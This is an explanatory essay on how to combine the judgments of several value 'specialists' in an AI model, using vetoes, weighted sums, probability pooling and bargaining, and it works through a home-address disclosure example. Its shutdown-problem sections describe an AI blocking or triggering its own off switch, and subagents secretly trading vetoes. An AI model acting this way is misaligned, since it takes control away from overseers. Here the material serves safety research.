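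Escalation works best if it separates lone objections from broader opposition. On the request example's agenda, a committee can accept a proposition when every specialist accepts it, reject it when at least two reject it, and leave it open when exactly one does. The resulting judgments are consistent and include everything that follows from them. For example, if everyone accepts p and two specialists reject r, the same two must reject q, so the committee rejects q too. In the tools request, the committee refuses and records both conditions as open, which reflects the specialists' opinions more fairly than rejecting both.

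The program can then send a request to a person whenever r is open. If specialists err independently at the 10% rate, a person would have to review 24% of good requests with three specialists, 33% with five and 39% with ten. A company that can't review a quarter of its good requests would need more accurate specialists or a narrower list of decisions that require unanimity.

### Changing which side the default is on

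An assessor can find out what a default protects by rewording the question. "Should the assistant share the address?" and "Should the assistant withhold the address?" are two wordings of the same decision. In the tools request, one specialist favours sharing and two favour withholding, so neither question gets a unanimous yes. A program that turns every disagreement into a no will withhold the address under the first wording and share it under the second.

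The conditions must be reversed too. The assistant should withhold the address if the requester is not entitled *or* the risk is unacceptable, and Nehring and Puppe's theorem requires a default of yes for verdicts of this form. A correct program therefore switches its default from no to yes when the wording is reversed, and the address stays private under both wordings. The assessor should first reverse the saved answers mechanically, which tests the program alone, and then ask the specialists the reworded questions, because their judgments may also change.

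A second version of the test changes what happens if the assistant does nothing. Suppose an email containing the address is already scheduled for the next morning, and the colleague asks the assistant to cancel it. If every action needs unanimous approval, one specialist can block the cancellation, and the email goes out. The developer can prevent this by defining the default as an outcome, such as keeping the address private, instead of as refusal or inaction. For each type of decision, the developer should be able to name the default outcome and say which value it compromises.

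## Vetoes over a series of choices

A committee that gives every specialist a veto may make sensible individual decisions and still do badly over a year. Suppose the committee also sets a standing policy on requests for home addresses. The options are the four from the earlier ranking example: hand the address over, forward the employee's message, ask the colleague for permission, or refuse. Managers propose changes to the policy one at a time, and the specialists judge each change by the same rankings.

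| Proposed change | Helpfulness | Harm-avoidance | Lawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse → forward | for | for | against |
| forward → hand over | for | against | for |
| hand over → refuse | against | for | for |
| refuse → ask | for | for | for |
| refuse → hand over | for | against | against |
| hand over → ask | against | for | for |

Under majority rule, the first three changes would all pass, and the committee would be back where it started. If each change cost €100, and its supporters thought it worth the price, the company would have paid €300 for nothing. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*, a series of steps that each look like an improvement but together leave the agent worse off. Cases like this are the basis for *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that an agent avoids needless losses only if it acts as though it were maximising a *utility function*, which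 assigns a number to every outcome.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked treatment of the classic theorem on utility functions, sets out two of the theorem's conditions. *Transitivity* requires an agent that prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z, which rules out cycles. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or counts them as equally good. Preferences that violate completeness are called *incomplete*, and they are much less clearly harmful to an agent than cyclic preferences.

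### Why a unanimous committee can't be pumped

With vetoes, the pump never starts, because some member opposes each of its three changes. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that no committee that requires unanimity can be pumped. Such a committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. If one step in a loop benefited a member, a later step would have to take that benefit away, and the member would veto it.

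The drawback is that the committee's preferences are incomplete. In the table, it will switch from refusing to asking, but it won't switch between either of those policies and handing addresses over, in either direction. No utility function fits this behaviour. If having no preference meant equal utility, refusing and asking would each have the same utility as handing over, and therefore the same utility as each other, but the committee prefers asking to refusing.

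The committee's policy therefore depends on its history. Even with the same specialists and values, a committee that starts by refusing can end up asking, while one that starts by handing over addresses keeps doing so. Wentworth sees the same pattern in financial markets, where the trades people will accept depend on how earlier trades divided the wealth.

He also argues the converse, that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, match those of some unanimous committee. Two members are enough to reproduce the policy choices here. From best to worst, one ranks the options hand over, forward, ask, refuse, and the other ranks them ask, refuse, forward, hand over. Like the three specialists, they agree only that asking beats refusing. An auditor who sees only which changes the committee accepts can't tell how many values it represents, or which ones.

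### Trading vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind after an objection from the AI researcher Nate Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee that requires unanimity misses opportunities, which its members can recover by trading vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and get a few chances to swap it for one with a different, randomly chosen topping. They swap only if both prefer the new topping.

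| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. They would then share one complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

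The contract can be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose that on 100 evenings they have mushroom and can swap only for anchovy, and on 300 evenings they have anchovy and can swap only for pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 100 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 100 | 300 | 900 | 1,000 |
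| David has a one-in-three chance of losing his veto | 0 | 300 | 100 | 1,100 | 600 |

David would reject the contract in the second row. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the two draw lots when they sign. In the third row, which shows averages over the draw, they eat anchovy as often as before. The only net change is that they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom on 100 evenings, a change both of them like.

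Wentworth and Lorell call a committee's preferences *strongly incomplete* if, for some options A, B and C, it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. C becomes more common if the members allow moves from A to C more often, and rarer if they allow moves from C to B more often. They can therefore set the probabilities of allowing these two moves so that C stays exactly as common as before while B replaces some of A.

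If no such trio exists, the options fall into groups that the committee can rank, and it has no preference between options in the same group. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have a reason to keep making contracts until the committee acts like a single utility maximiser. Under further conditions, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that this maximiser's utility would be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

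The address policies are also strongly incomplete, with refusing as A, asking as B and handing over as C, so the specialists have something to trade here too.

### What the bargain assumes

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and point out several of its assumptions. The members are shortsighted when they consider a swap, since they ignore what it might lead to, but farsighted when they sign the contract. This combination would be odd in a person, but it makes more sense if a designer or a training process adjusts the members' preferences in advance.

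The members also need similar beliefs about which offers will come. If John and David expected 100 mushroom evenings but got only 10, the contract in the third row would leave David with 830 points instead of the 910 he would have had without it. People with different forecasts might still reach a deal by betting or buying insurance, but Wentworth and Lorell don't work this out. If the members' plans change as they learn more, the contract also has to specify how they will respond to new information, which makes it harder to write than a fixed ranking.

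Finally, the members must be able to make and enforce a deal. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, one commenter notes that contracts may be hard to make and cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation can't always be brought to make a worthwhile trade. Specialists that misreport how much they care about an issue would have the same problem.

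Another commenter raises the problem of irreversible choices. The bargain requires a way to get from A to C and from C to B, and no trade can reverse a death. If a company reverses an address policy, it still can't take back the addresses that the assistant gave out in the meantime.

### Vetoing plans instead of steps

The pizza example depends on members vetoing one trade at a time. In the same discussion, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that the agent judge whole sequences of trades, and never follow one sequence if another is at least as good by every member's standard and better by at least one's. Under this rule, if John and David know that a pepperoni offer will follow, they accept anchovy first without needing a contract.

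Wentworth replies that an agent rarely knows which offers are coming. Thornley answers that the agent can evaluate an uncertain offer as a lottery, and that it has no reason to change its preferences over a missed opportunity it didn't know about. I find the second answer weaker for trained systems, since training can penalise a system for missing gains it never noticed.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal version of this defence. An agent is *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under Petersen's rule, the agent looks at the plans still open to it, discards any that it likes less than another, and follows any remaining plan that it had no reason to discard earlier. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule is invulnerable, even when it is uncertain about the future. *Beyond Preferences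 in AI Alignment* (2024) uses this result to oppose the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump argument for completeness and to argue that rational agents need not be utility maximisers.

A long series of choices might still gradually force the agent to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. He argues that this doesn't happen to an agent that knows what choices it may face. He proves that unforeseen choices cause no trammelling if they bring no new options, and no more than a fixed amount if they do.

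Wentworth thinks this removes the problem only by definition. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but Petersen sees no harm in that because the mule could equally have chosen the water. Wentworth objects that from then on the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences, and its behaviour is what matters for safety.

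A committee could adopt Petersen's rule by letting specialists compare whole plans instead of single steps. But several plans would usually survive, and the designer would need an arbitrary tie-breaker to choose among them. The theorem also concerns a single agent, not a group whose members can make side deals. Petersen considers collusion between subagents the main hurdle to building such an agent out of a committee.

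### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

This dispute matters for safety because incomplete preferences might help people keep control of an AI system. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth (2023) explains that people want a system that spends resources on doing its job well while it is running, but not on getting its off switch pressed or on stopping anyone from pressing it. Suppose the system will spend resources to turn a poor result (A) into a good one (B), but not to exchange either result for shutdown (C), or shutdown for either result. Its preferences are then strongly incomplete.

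An arrangement like the pizza contract would be dangerous here. The system could press its own off switch in some cases where it expects a poor result, and block the switch in others where it expects a good one. It would be off just as often, but no longer at the times people chose.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. The agent chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths, whereas Wentworth's committee keeps what it has. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect when it is shut down.

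Thornley illustrated this with an example in the discussion of Wentworth's post. The agent loses 1 unit of utility by blocking the off switch, but doing so makes a later shutdown more likely. The percentages here are invented.

| | Utility if shut down early | Utility if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Block it | 0 | 2 | 90% |

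An ordinary utility maximiser expects 1.2 units from leaving the switch alone and 1.8 from blocking it, so it blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each time of shutdown. Blocking is worse for both times, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Thornley argues that trammelling can't undo this, because it only fills gaps in an agent's preferences, and this agent already has a definite preference for leaving the switch alone. The argument depends on resistance always involving some loss for the agent.

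Thornley says that the agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past events affect a present choice, but a designer only needs it to be possible. The training method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thornley and colleagues have tested it on simple agents and report that it works well. This is encouraging, but those agents are much simpler than a committee of language models.

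The later paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of an "assistance game", in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that a person signals to it. The person's message includes an instruction about shutdown. The machine can follow the instruction, or it can block or cause its own shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how hard the problem is. Thornley had earlier proved three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. The 2026 paper objects to a condition that makes agents indifferent to whether they tried to manipulate the switch. An agent that cares about people's preferences wouldn't be indifferent, because it would mind having tried to avoid an order. If this is right, a well-aligned system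 may not need incomplete preferences to accept shutdown. The objection doesn't help with a system that cares little about what people want, and Thornley designed his proposal with such failures in mind.

### What a safety specialist might sell

Suppose each of the company's 20 departments has its own address policy. Ten refuse all requests and ten hand addresses over. Managers in the departments that refuse propose handing addresses over, and managers in the other ten propose asking for permission. Harm-avoidance and Lawfulness veto the proposals to hand addresses over, and Helpfulness vetoes the proposals to ask for permission.

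If the specialists trade vetoes, all 20 changes pass. The number of departments that hand addresses over stays at ten, while the number that refuse falls from ten to zero and ten now ask first. Specialists that only count departments all consider this an improvement. But as with the off switch, the totals don't show that different people now bear the risk. The assistant now gives out the addresses of people it used to protect, without asking them.

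Harm-avoidance worked correctly and made a good bargain by its own measure, but that measure left out something its veto had been protecting. One reason for designers to give a safety specialist a veto is that they don't trust any score to capture everything that could go wrong. Once the specialist can trade the veto for a better score, it protects only against the harms that the score captures. A wrong forecast can do similar damage, as it did to David.

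If the designer bans trading, the ten refusing departments keep refusing, although every specialist would rather they asked. This loss is easy to avoid, because a direct change from refusing to asking would pass unanimously. The designer could add a component that looks for such changes and proposes them first. Other gains require a specialist to give way in some cases in return for concessions in others, and a committee that bans trading cannot get those gains.

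A ban may also be hard to enforce. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training could complete a system's preferences without an explicit contract. As with vote trading, the risk is greatest if developers reward the specialists for joint results. Training each specialist separately would reduce it.

A compromise is to allow trading on routine matters but make a few vetoes non-transferable. The designer could do this by giving a specialist non-Archimedean utilities, which rank one consideration so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. A specialist that ranked the safety of people's addresses this way would not trade its veto for any gain on other matters. It would also refuse even a tiny extra risk in exchange for a very large benefit, so the designer should reserve such rankings for a short list of harms.

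### One veto to protect the off switch

An appealing use of a non-transferable veto is to have one subagent block every plan that would prevent people from shutting the system down. The other specialists could then pursue their values freely, and a single objection could stop a dangerous plan.

However, this subagent must itself be specified correctly. The designer needs a component that reliably values people's ability to use the switch, and building one was the original problem. The committee narrows the task, because this component doesn't have to be helpful or know the law, but it still has to recognise what counts as preventing shutdown.

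Thornley points out that a system resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines a money-making AI that persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The stipend could be a legitimate way to earn money for its owner, or a bribe to keep it running. A subagent that vetoed anything making shutdown less likely would block much good work, while one that checked only for physical interference with the switch would miss the bribe.

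*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) proposes a system of two subagents, each with a veto. One pursues the system's ordinary goal and acts as if nobody will press the shutdown switch, while the other pursues a shutdown goal and acts as if somebody certainly will. Neither has a reason to tamper with the switch, because each treats the switch's position as already settled.

Readers of the proposal pointed out that either subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share of what it wanted. The shutdown subagent might also reject an investment of 1 unit now that returns 10 at every later step, because it expects to be switched off before the first return. Wentworth replied that whether it does so depends on how the designer writes its utility function. He also expects the two subagents to merge into something like a single utility maximiser, whose apparent estimate of the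 chance of shutdown would mostly reflect their relative bargaining power and so would mislead an auditor who read it as a forecast.

### Signs of a traded veto

An assessor can test whether the final policy depends on history by starting the committee from each of the four address policies and making the same proposals in different orders. If the final policy varies, the developer should be able to justify the starting point. The assessor can also search the log for sets of vetoed changes that every specialist would have accepted as a package. Counting these sets shows how much is lost by banning trades.

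Finding a trade that nobody authorised is harder, because the only sign of it in the log may be a missing objection. The assessor can give the same proposal to a fresh copy of the safety specialist that has no record of earlier decisions. If the fresh copy objects but the original didn't, something earlier in the series changed the original's answer. The original may have learned a relevant fact, so the assessor should give the fresh copy all the facts but not the other specialists' votes. If the copy still objects, and the other specialists dropped some of their own objections at about the same time, the safety specialist may well have traded vetoes with them. As in the test for misreporting, the assessor should also try a version of the safety specialist saved before the specialists trained together.

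## Weighting and pooling values instead of voting

A vote counts a specialist's mildest and strongest objections equally. If the specialists instead score how strongly they favour each option, the committee can add up the scores and choose the option with the highest total. Totals can't form a cycle, so this removes the one that appeared when the specialists ranked handing over the address, forwarding the employee's message and refusing. Adding scores also avoids Arrow's impossibility result, because the comparison between two options no longer depends only on how each specialist ranks them.

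Suppose each specialist gives its favourite option 10 points and its least favourite 0. The scores below fit the earlier rankings.

| | Hand over | Forward | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Harm-avoidance | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Lawfulness | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | **18** |

The assistant refuses. As with averages, a specialist can gain by exaggerating, but suppose for now that all three are honest.

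### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for adding scores comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes depend on chance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives its three conditions, which for a committee are as follows:

- Each member's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
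- The committee's own preferences obey them too.
- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the committee. If some member also finds it strictly better, the committee does too.

The first condition gives the scores an exact meaning. Helpfulness's 6 for forwarding means that it is indifferent between forwarding for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of handing over the address and a 40% chance of refusing. The theorem concludes that the committee's utility for any outcome x is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with positive weights:

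U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

If each member gets the same expected utility from two lotteries, the third condition makes the committee indifferent between them. The committee's utility therefore depends only on the list of members' expected utilities. If a coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two, and the same holds for the committee. A function that preserves averages must be a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which gives a new proof.

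The second condition requires complete preferences, so it excludes the committee that acts only when its members are unanimous, along with any design that relies on incomplete preferences to keep an off switch usable.

### Where the weights come from

Expected utility theory does not fix the zero point or the unit of each specialist's scale. Doubling all of Helpfulness's scores leaves it indifferent between forwarding and the same 60% gamble, but it can change the committee's decision.

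| Helpfulness's scores multiplied by | Hand over | Forward | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 16 | **18** |
| 1.5 | 18 | **19** | 18 |
| 2 | **23** | 22 | 18 |

The assistant goes from refusing to forwarding to handing over the address, although no specialist has changed its mind about anything. (Adding the same number to all of Helpfulness's scores would make no difference.)

Doubling a specialist's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone chooses a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) attributes the open weights in Harsanyi's formula to the many valid choices of common unit. Greaves accepts that, for this reason, Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

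Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society. The argument has some appeal when applied to people, who arguably matter equally. It is much less convincing when applied to values, because the observer could not turn out to be a value, and there is no obvious reason why lawfulness and helpfulness should count the same.

In practice, designers choose a method of putting the scores on a common scale, such as the 0-to-10 range. This range has the weakness that adding an option can change the scores of the others. Suppose the list also includes posting the whole staff directory online. Helpfulness scores this as high as handing over the address. Harm-avoidance and Lawfulness would score it −10 on their old scales, so the program has to compress their other scores to fit it into the 0-to-10 range.

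| | Hand over | Forward | Refuse | Post directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Harm-avoidance | 5 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Lawfulness | 6.5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | **21.5** | 21 | 19 | 10 |

The assistant now hands over the address because someone added a terrible option that it was never going to choose.

Ecoffet and Lehman use another method from the literature on moral uncertainty: they scale each theory's scores to have the same variance. For a series of decisions, the designer must also choose which situations to calculate the variance over. Ecoffet and Lehman use the situations the system can encounter under its policy, so a change in the requests an assistant receives could change the relative weights of its values.

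Even a small technical choice, such as how to scale each person's weights before averaging them, can change the result. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and notes that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares about both equally. The second criterion then gets 29% of the total weight under the paper's method and 25% under the alternative.

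A designer could ask people for the weights, but people disagree about these too. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's value system as a table of ratings (how well each option serves each value) and a set of weights. In its example, four friends compare a private car with car sharing by power, tradition and safety. For one friend, who drives badly and puts 60% of the weight on safety, car sharing scores 4.4 and the private car 3.6. If we average the four friends' weights and apply them to this friend's ratings, the private car wins by 4.05 to 3.95.

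Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues avoid a single compromise by sorting people into groups that can agree on ratings and weights within limits each person sets. In two case studies, this left individuals substantially better off than existing methods did. The method suits decisions that affect only the group, but the employee who wants a colleague's address might belong to a different group from that colleague.

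### When the specialists disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members agree on how likely each outcome is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens when they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

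If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives a red cake entirely to Alice and a green cake entirely to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

No robot with fixed weights can match it. Once the robot has seen the cake, its colour doesn't affect how much anyone values a slice. Such a robot gives everything to Bob if Alice's share of the weight is below one-third, splits the cake if her share is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives everything to Alice if her share is above two-thirds. Even breaking ties by colour at the two boundaries doesn't give both of them 27.

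Critch and Russell prove that, to avoid leaving such gains unclaimed, the robot must judge each action by each owner's own beliefs. It must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that this owner had assigned to what the robot has since observed:

current weight of owner j = wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far)

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice has 90% of the total. If the owners share beliefs, the multipliers are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

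This rule is worrying when applied to a committee of values, because a value loses weight when its subagent forecasts poorly. Suppose Helpfulness predicts that 1% of disclosures will lead to a harassment complaint, and Harm-avoidance predicts 10%. After 20 disclosures without a complaint, the multipliers are 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 and 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so Helpfulness's share of the weight rises from 50% to 87%. Alice and Bob can accept such a shift because they both wanted the bet, but Harm-avoidance's poor forecast is no reason to care less about protecting people.

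Greaves cites an objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. A designer could apply this by having one component estimate the probabilities while the specialists only rate the outcomes. The weights can then stay fixed, though any error in the shared estimates will affect every specialist.

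The alternative, respecting every member's forecasts, can leave someone with no influence. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers a planner who must respect the unanimous preferences of members who each entertain a range of probabilities. Under its assumptions, the planner can give everyone a positive weight only if the members' most plausible estimates overlap.

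### What the scores leave out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises objections that remain even if the specialists share a scale and a forecast. One is that people's answers in training may not measure what the designer wants to add up. For example, users might say they would enjoy an assistant that writes out copyrighted stories, and the total would then reflect their enjoyment rather than what they would think right overall. Similarly, if most of the people who rate harmfulness overlook some form of discrimination, counting every rating equally will teach the system to overlook it.

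The paper suggests other ways to combine judgments in these cases, such as giving copyright holders a veto or choosing raters from the people a harm affects most. In the address request, this might mean giving the colleague's view of the risk more weight than the views of a thousand employees who want easier lookups.

A deeper objection is that some choices involve values with no common measure, even for one person. A weighted sum always sets an exchange rate between them, and the paper argues that utility theory alone can't justify one. This applies to a committee of values, since needing a separate specialist for each value may reflect the lack of a common measure.

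Other objections concern a single system that optimises the preferences of all humanity. Such a system would face an intractable planning problem, no developer would have an incentive to make it impartial, and it would concentrate enormous power. These objections apply only weakly to a workplace assistant choosing among three options.

The paper instead proposes aligning each system with norms for its role that the people affected could agree on. For example, the company's staff might agree that the assistant should never give out a home address without consent. The assistant could follow that rule without comparing units of helpfulness and privacy. If people can't agree, the paper suggests using norms they would hypothetically accept, but someone then has to decide what those are. This approach moves the problem of combining values from individual requests to the rules, where people can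 at least see and debate the result.

### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, take a different approach to the problem of units. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training rewards it for assigning a high log-probability to the text it learns from. They therefore model a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treat the log-probability of each outcome as its utility to the subagent, so the subagent favours more probable outcomes.

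They compare two ways of combining the distributions, with weights βᵢ that add up to 1. The *linear pool* takes a weighted average:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. The linear pool is equivalent to choosing a subagent by lottery and letting it act. The logarithmic pool is Harsanyi's weighted sum applied to log-probabilities and converted back into probabilities. It also gives each subagent a kind of veto, because an outcome that one subagent considers almost impossible stays unlikely in the pool.

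The *welfare gap* measures whether a subagent gains by joining:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

The first sum is the subagent's expected utility if the pool chooses the outcome, and the second is its expected utility if it chooses alone. A pool is strictly unanimous if the gap is positive for every member.

Suppose the only outcomes are complying and refusing. Helpfulness gives complying a probability of 0.9, Harm-avoidance gives it 0.1, and they have equal weights. Both pools then give it 0.5. With two outcomes, the gap simplifies to (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)), where x is the pool's probability of complying and xᵢ is the subagent's own. Using natural logarithms:

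- Helpfulness: (0.5 − 0.9) × log 9 = −0.88
- Harm-avoidance: (0.5 − 0.1) × log(1/9) = −0.88

Any compromise between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 leaves both subagents worse off than acting alone, so changing the weights can't help. If the two subagents favor the same outcome, one gains at the other's expense. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the logarithmic pool gives 0.82, so the less confident subagent gains 0.10 and the more confident one loses 0.17.

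Lee and colleagues prove that with two outcomes, two subagents that disagree can never both gain from logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling can't benefit every member however many outcomes there are, because averaging makes the pool more uncertain than its members are on average. With three or more outcomes, however, logarithmic pooling can make every member better off. One of their constructions, with the outcomes renamed to fit the address request, gives these figures:

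| | Forward | Hand over | Refuse | Welfare gap for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | |
| Harm-avoidance | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.23 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | +0.13 |

For any number of subagents, there are distributions for which every choice of positive weights leaves at least one subagent worse off, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.1. A subagent can also gain from joining the pool while one of its parts loses. For example, if Harm-avoidance consists of one part for physical danger and another for privacy, pooling can benefit Harm-avoidance as a whole but leave its privacy part worse off.

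Suppose a designer raises the weight of a benevolent subagent in this model but keeps the system's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the increase is large enough, either a subagent that pulls the other way must gain weight or one that pulls the same way must lose some. Lee and colleagues propose this as an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model towards a trait can make the opposite trait easier to elicit.

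### How far a log-probability stands for a value

Treating log-probability as utility ties the theory to how language models learn, but a subagent can predict an outcome without preferring it. A harm specialist might give misuse a high probability because it expects misuse, and under this theory that would mean it wants misuse. The interpretation makes more sense when the probabilities describe which action a subagent would choose.

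Logarithmic pooling also fixes the units by definition. Doubling a specialist's utilities in Harsanyi's framework leaves its preferences unchanged, but doubling Helpfulness's log-probabilities and renormalizing raises its 0.9 to 0.988. With equal weights, the pool's probability of complying then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A subagent therefore gains influence by putting more probability on one option, whether or not more is at stake.

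Under the welfare gap, a subagent that gives complying a probability of 0.9 would gain 0.22 if the system always complied, so acting alone isn't best by its own measure. In the example with three outcomes, both subagents already favour forwarding the message, and they gain because the pool forwards it more often. An ordinary majority vote would also have chosen forwarding. The theorem shows that some compromises benefit everyone, but this example involves much less conflict than the tools request.

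Lee and colleagues present their results as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that the subagents correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network. The mathematics applies more directly to a designed committee, provided each specialist outputs a distribution over the committee's possible actions.

### Bargaining between values

A third approach is to let the specialists bargain. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) treats a decision as a negotiation among parts of a person, each committed to a different moral theory. The standard rule in bargaining theory is the Nash solution, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It starts from a *disagreement point*, the result if the parties fail to agree. Among the options that leave no party worse off than that point, it picks the one with the largest product of the parties' gains.

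In the earlier case, the assistant can attach up to ten safeguards to a disclosure. Suppose Helpfulness gives a disclosure with s safeguards a score of 12 − s, Harm-avoidance gives it s − 2, and both give a refusal 0. The two scores add up to 10 for any number of safeguards, so all eleven versions of the disclosure tie. Multiplying Helpfulness's scores by 1.01 would give the version with no safeguards the highest total, and multiplying them by 0.99 would give it to the version with all ten.

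The Nash solution is more stable because rescaling one subagent's scores doesn't change it. If disagreement means refusal and s is the number of safeguards, the product (12 − s)(s − 2) is largest at seven. Doubling Helpfulness's scores doubles the product for every option, so the answer is still seven. The committee doesn't need a common unit, but the answer now depends on the disagreement point.

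| If the specialists don't agree | Helpfulness gets | Harm-avoidance gets | Safeguards under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A coin toss decides whose favourite wins | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| It discloses without safeguards | 12 | −2 | 0 |

As with vetoes, the default determines who has bargaining power. In the earlier choice between handing over, forwarding and refusing, Lawfulness prefers refusing. If refusal is also the disagreement point (the outcome when bargaining fails), Lawfulness will accept nothing else.

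The Nash solution also requires some comparison between values. It treats a 10% increase in one specialist's gain as roughly offsetting a 10% fall in another's. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* derives both Harsanyi's sum and the Nash product from one theory, in which they differ only in their implicit choice of unit.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each moral theory receives a share of a person's resources proportional to the person's credence in it, and representatives of the theories then trade. This suits dividing money or time. A company could similarly give each specialist a share of its human reviewers' hours. But the specialists can't divide a home address among themselves, and someone would still have to set the shares.

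The designer must also decide how many requests the specialists should bargain over at once. Negotiating a year's requests together lets the specialists concede on some in exchange for concessions on others, but the result depends on forecasts of what people will ask.

### Testing the designer's choices

Each method relies on something that the specialists' judgments don't determine. An assessor can vary it while keeping those judgments the same.

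| Method | What the designer stipulates | What the assessor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The units, the weights and whose forecasts to use | Multiply one specialist's scores by 1.5, or add an option nobody would choose |
| Linear or logarithmic pool | That probabilities measure preferences, and the weights | Make one specialist's distribution more or less concentrated without changing the order of its options |
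| Nash bargaining | The disagreement point and which decisions to combine | Replace refusal with another default, or bargain over ten requests together |

The assessor should report how far each setting can move before a decision changes. In this section's first example, the assistant still refuses if Helpfulness's scores are multiplied by anything up to 1.33, and it hands over the address if the multiplier is above 1.75. If the designer can't explain why the right multiplier is below 1.33, the scores alone don't justify the refusal.

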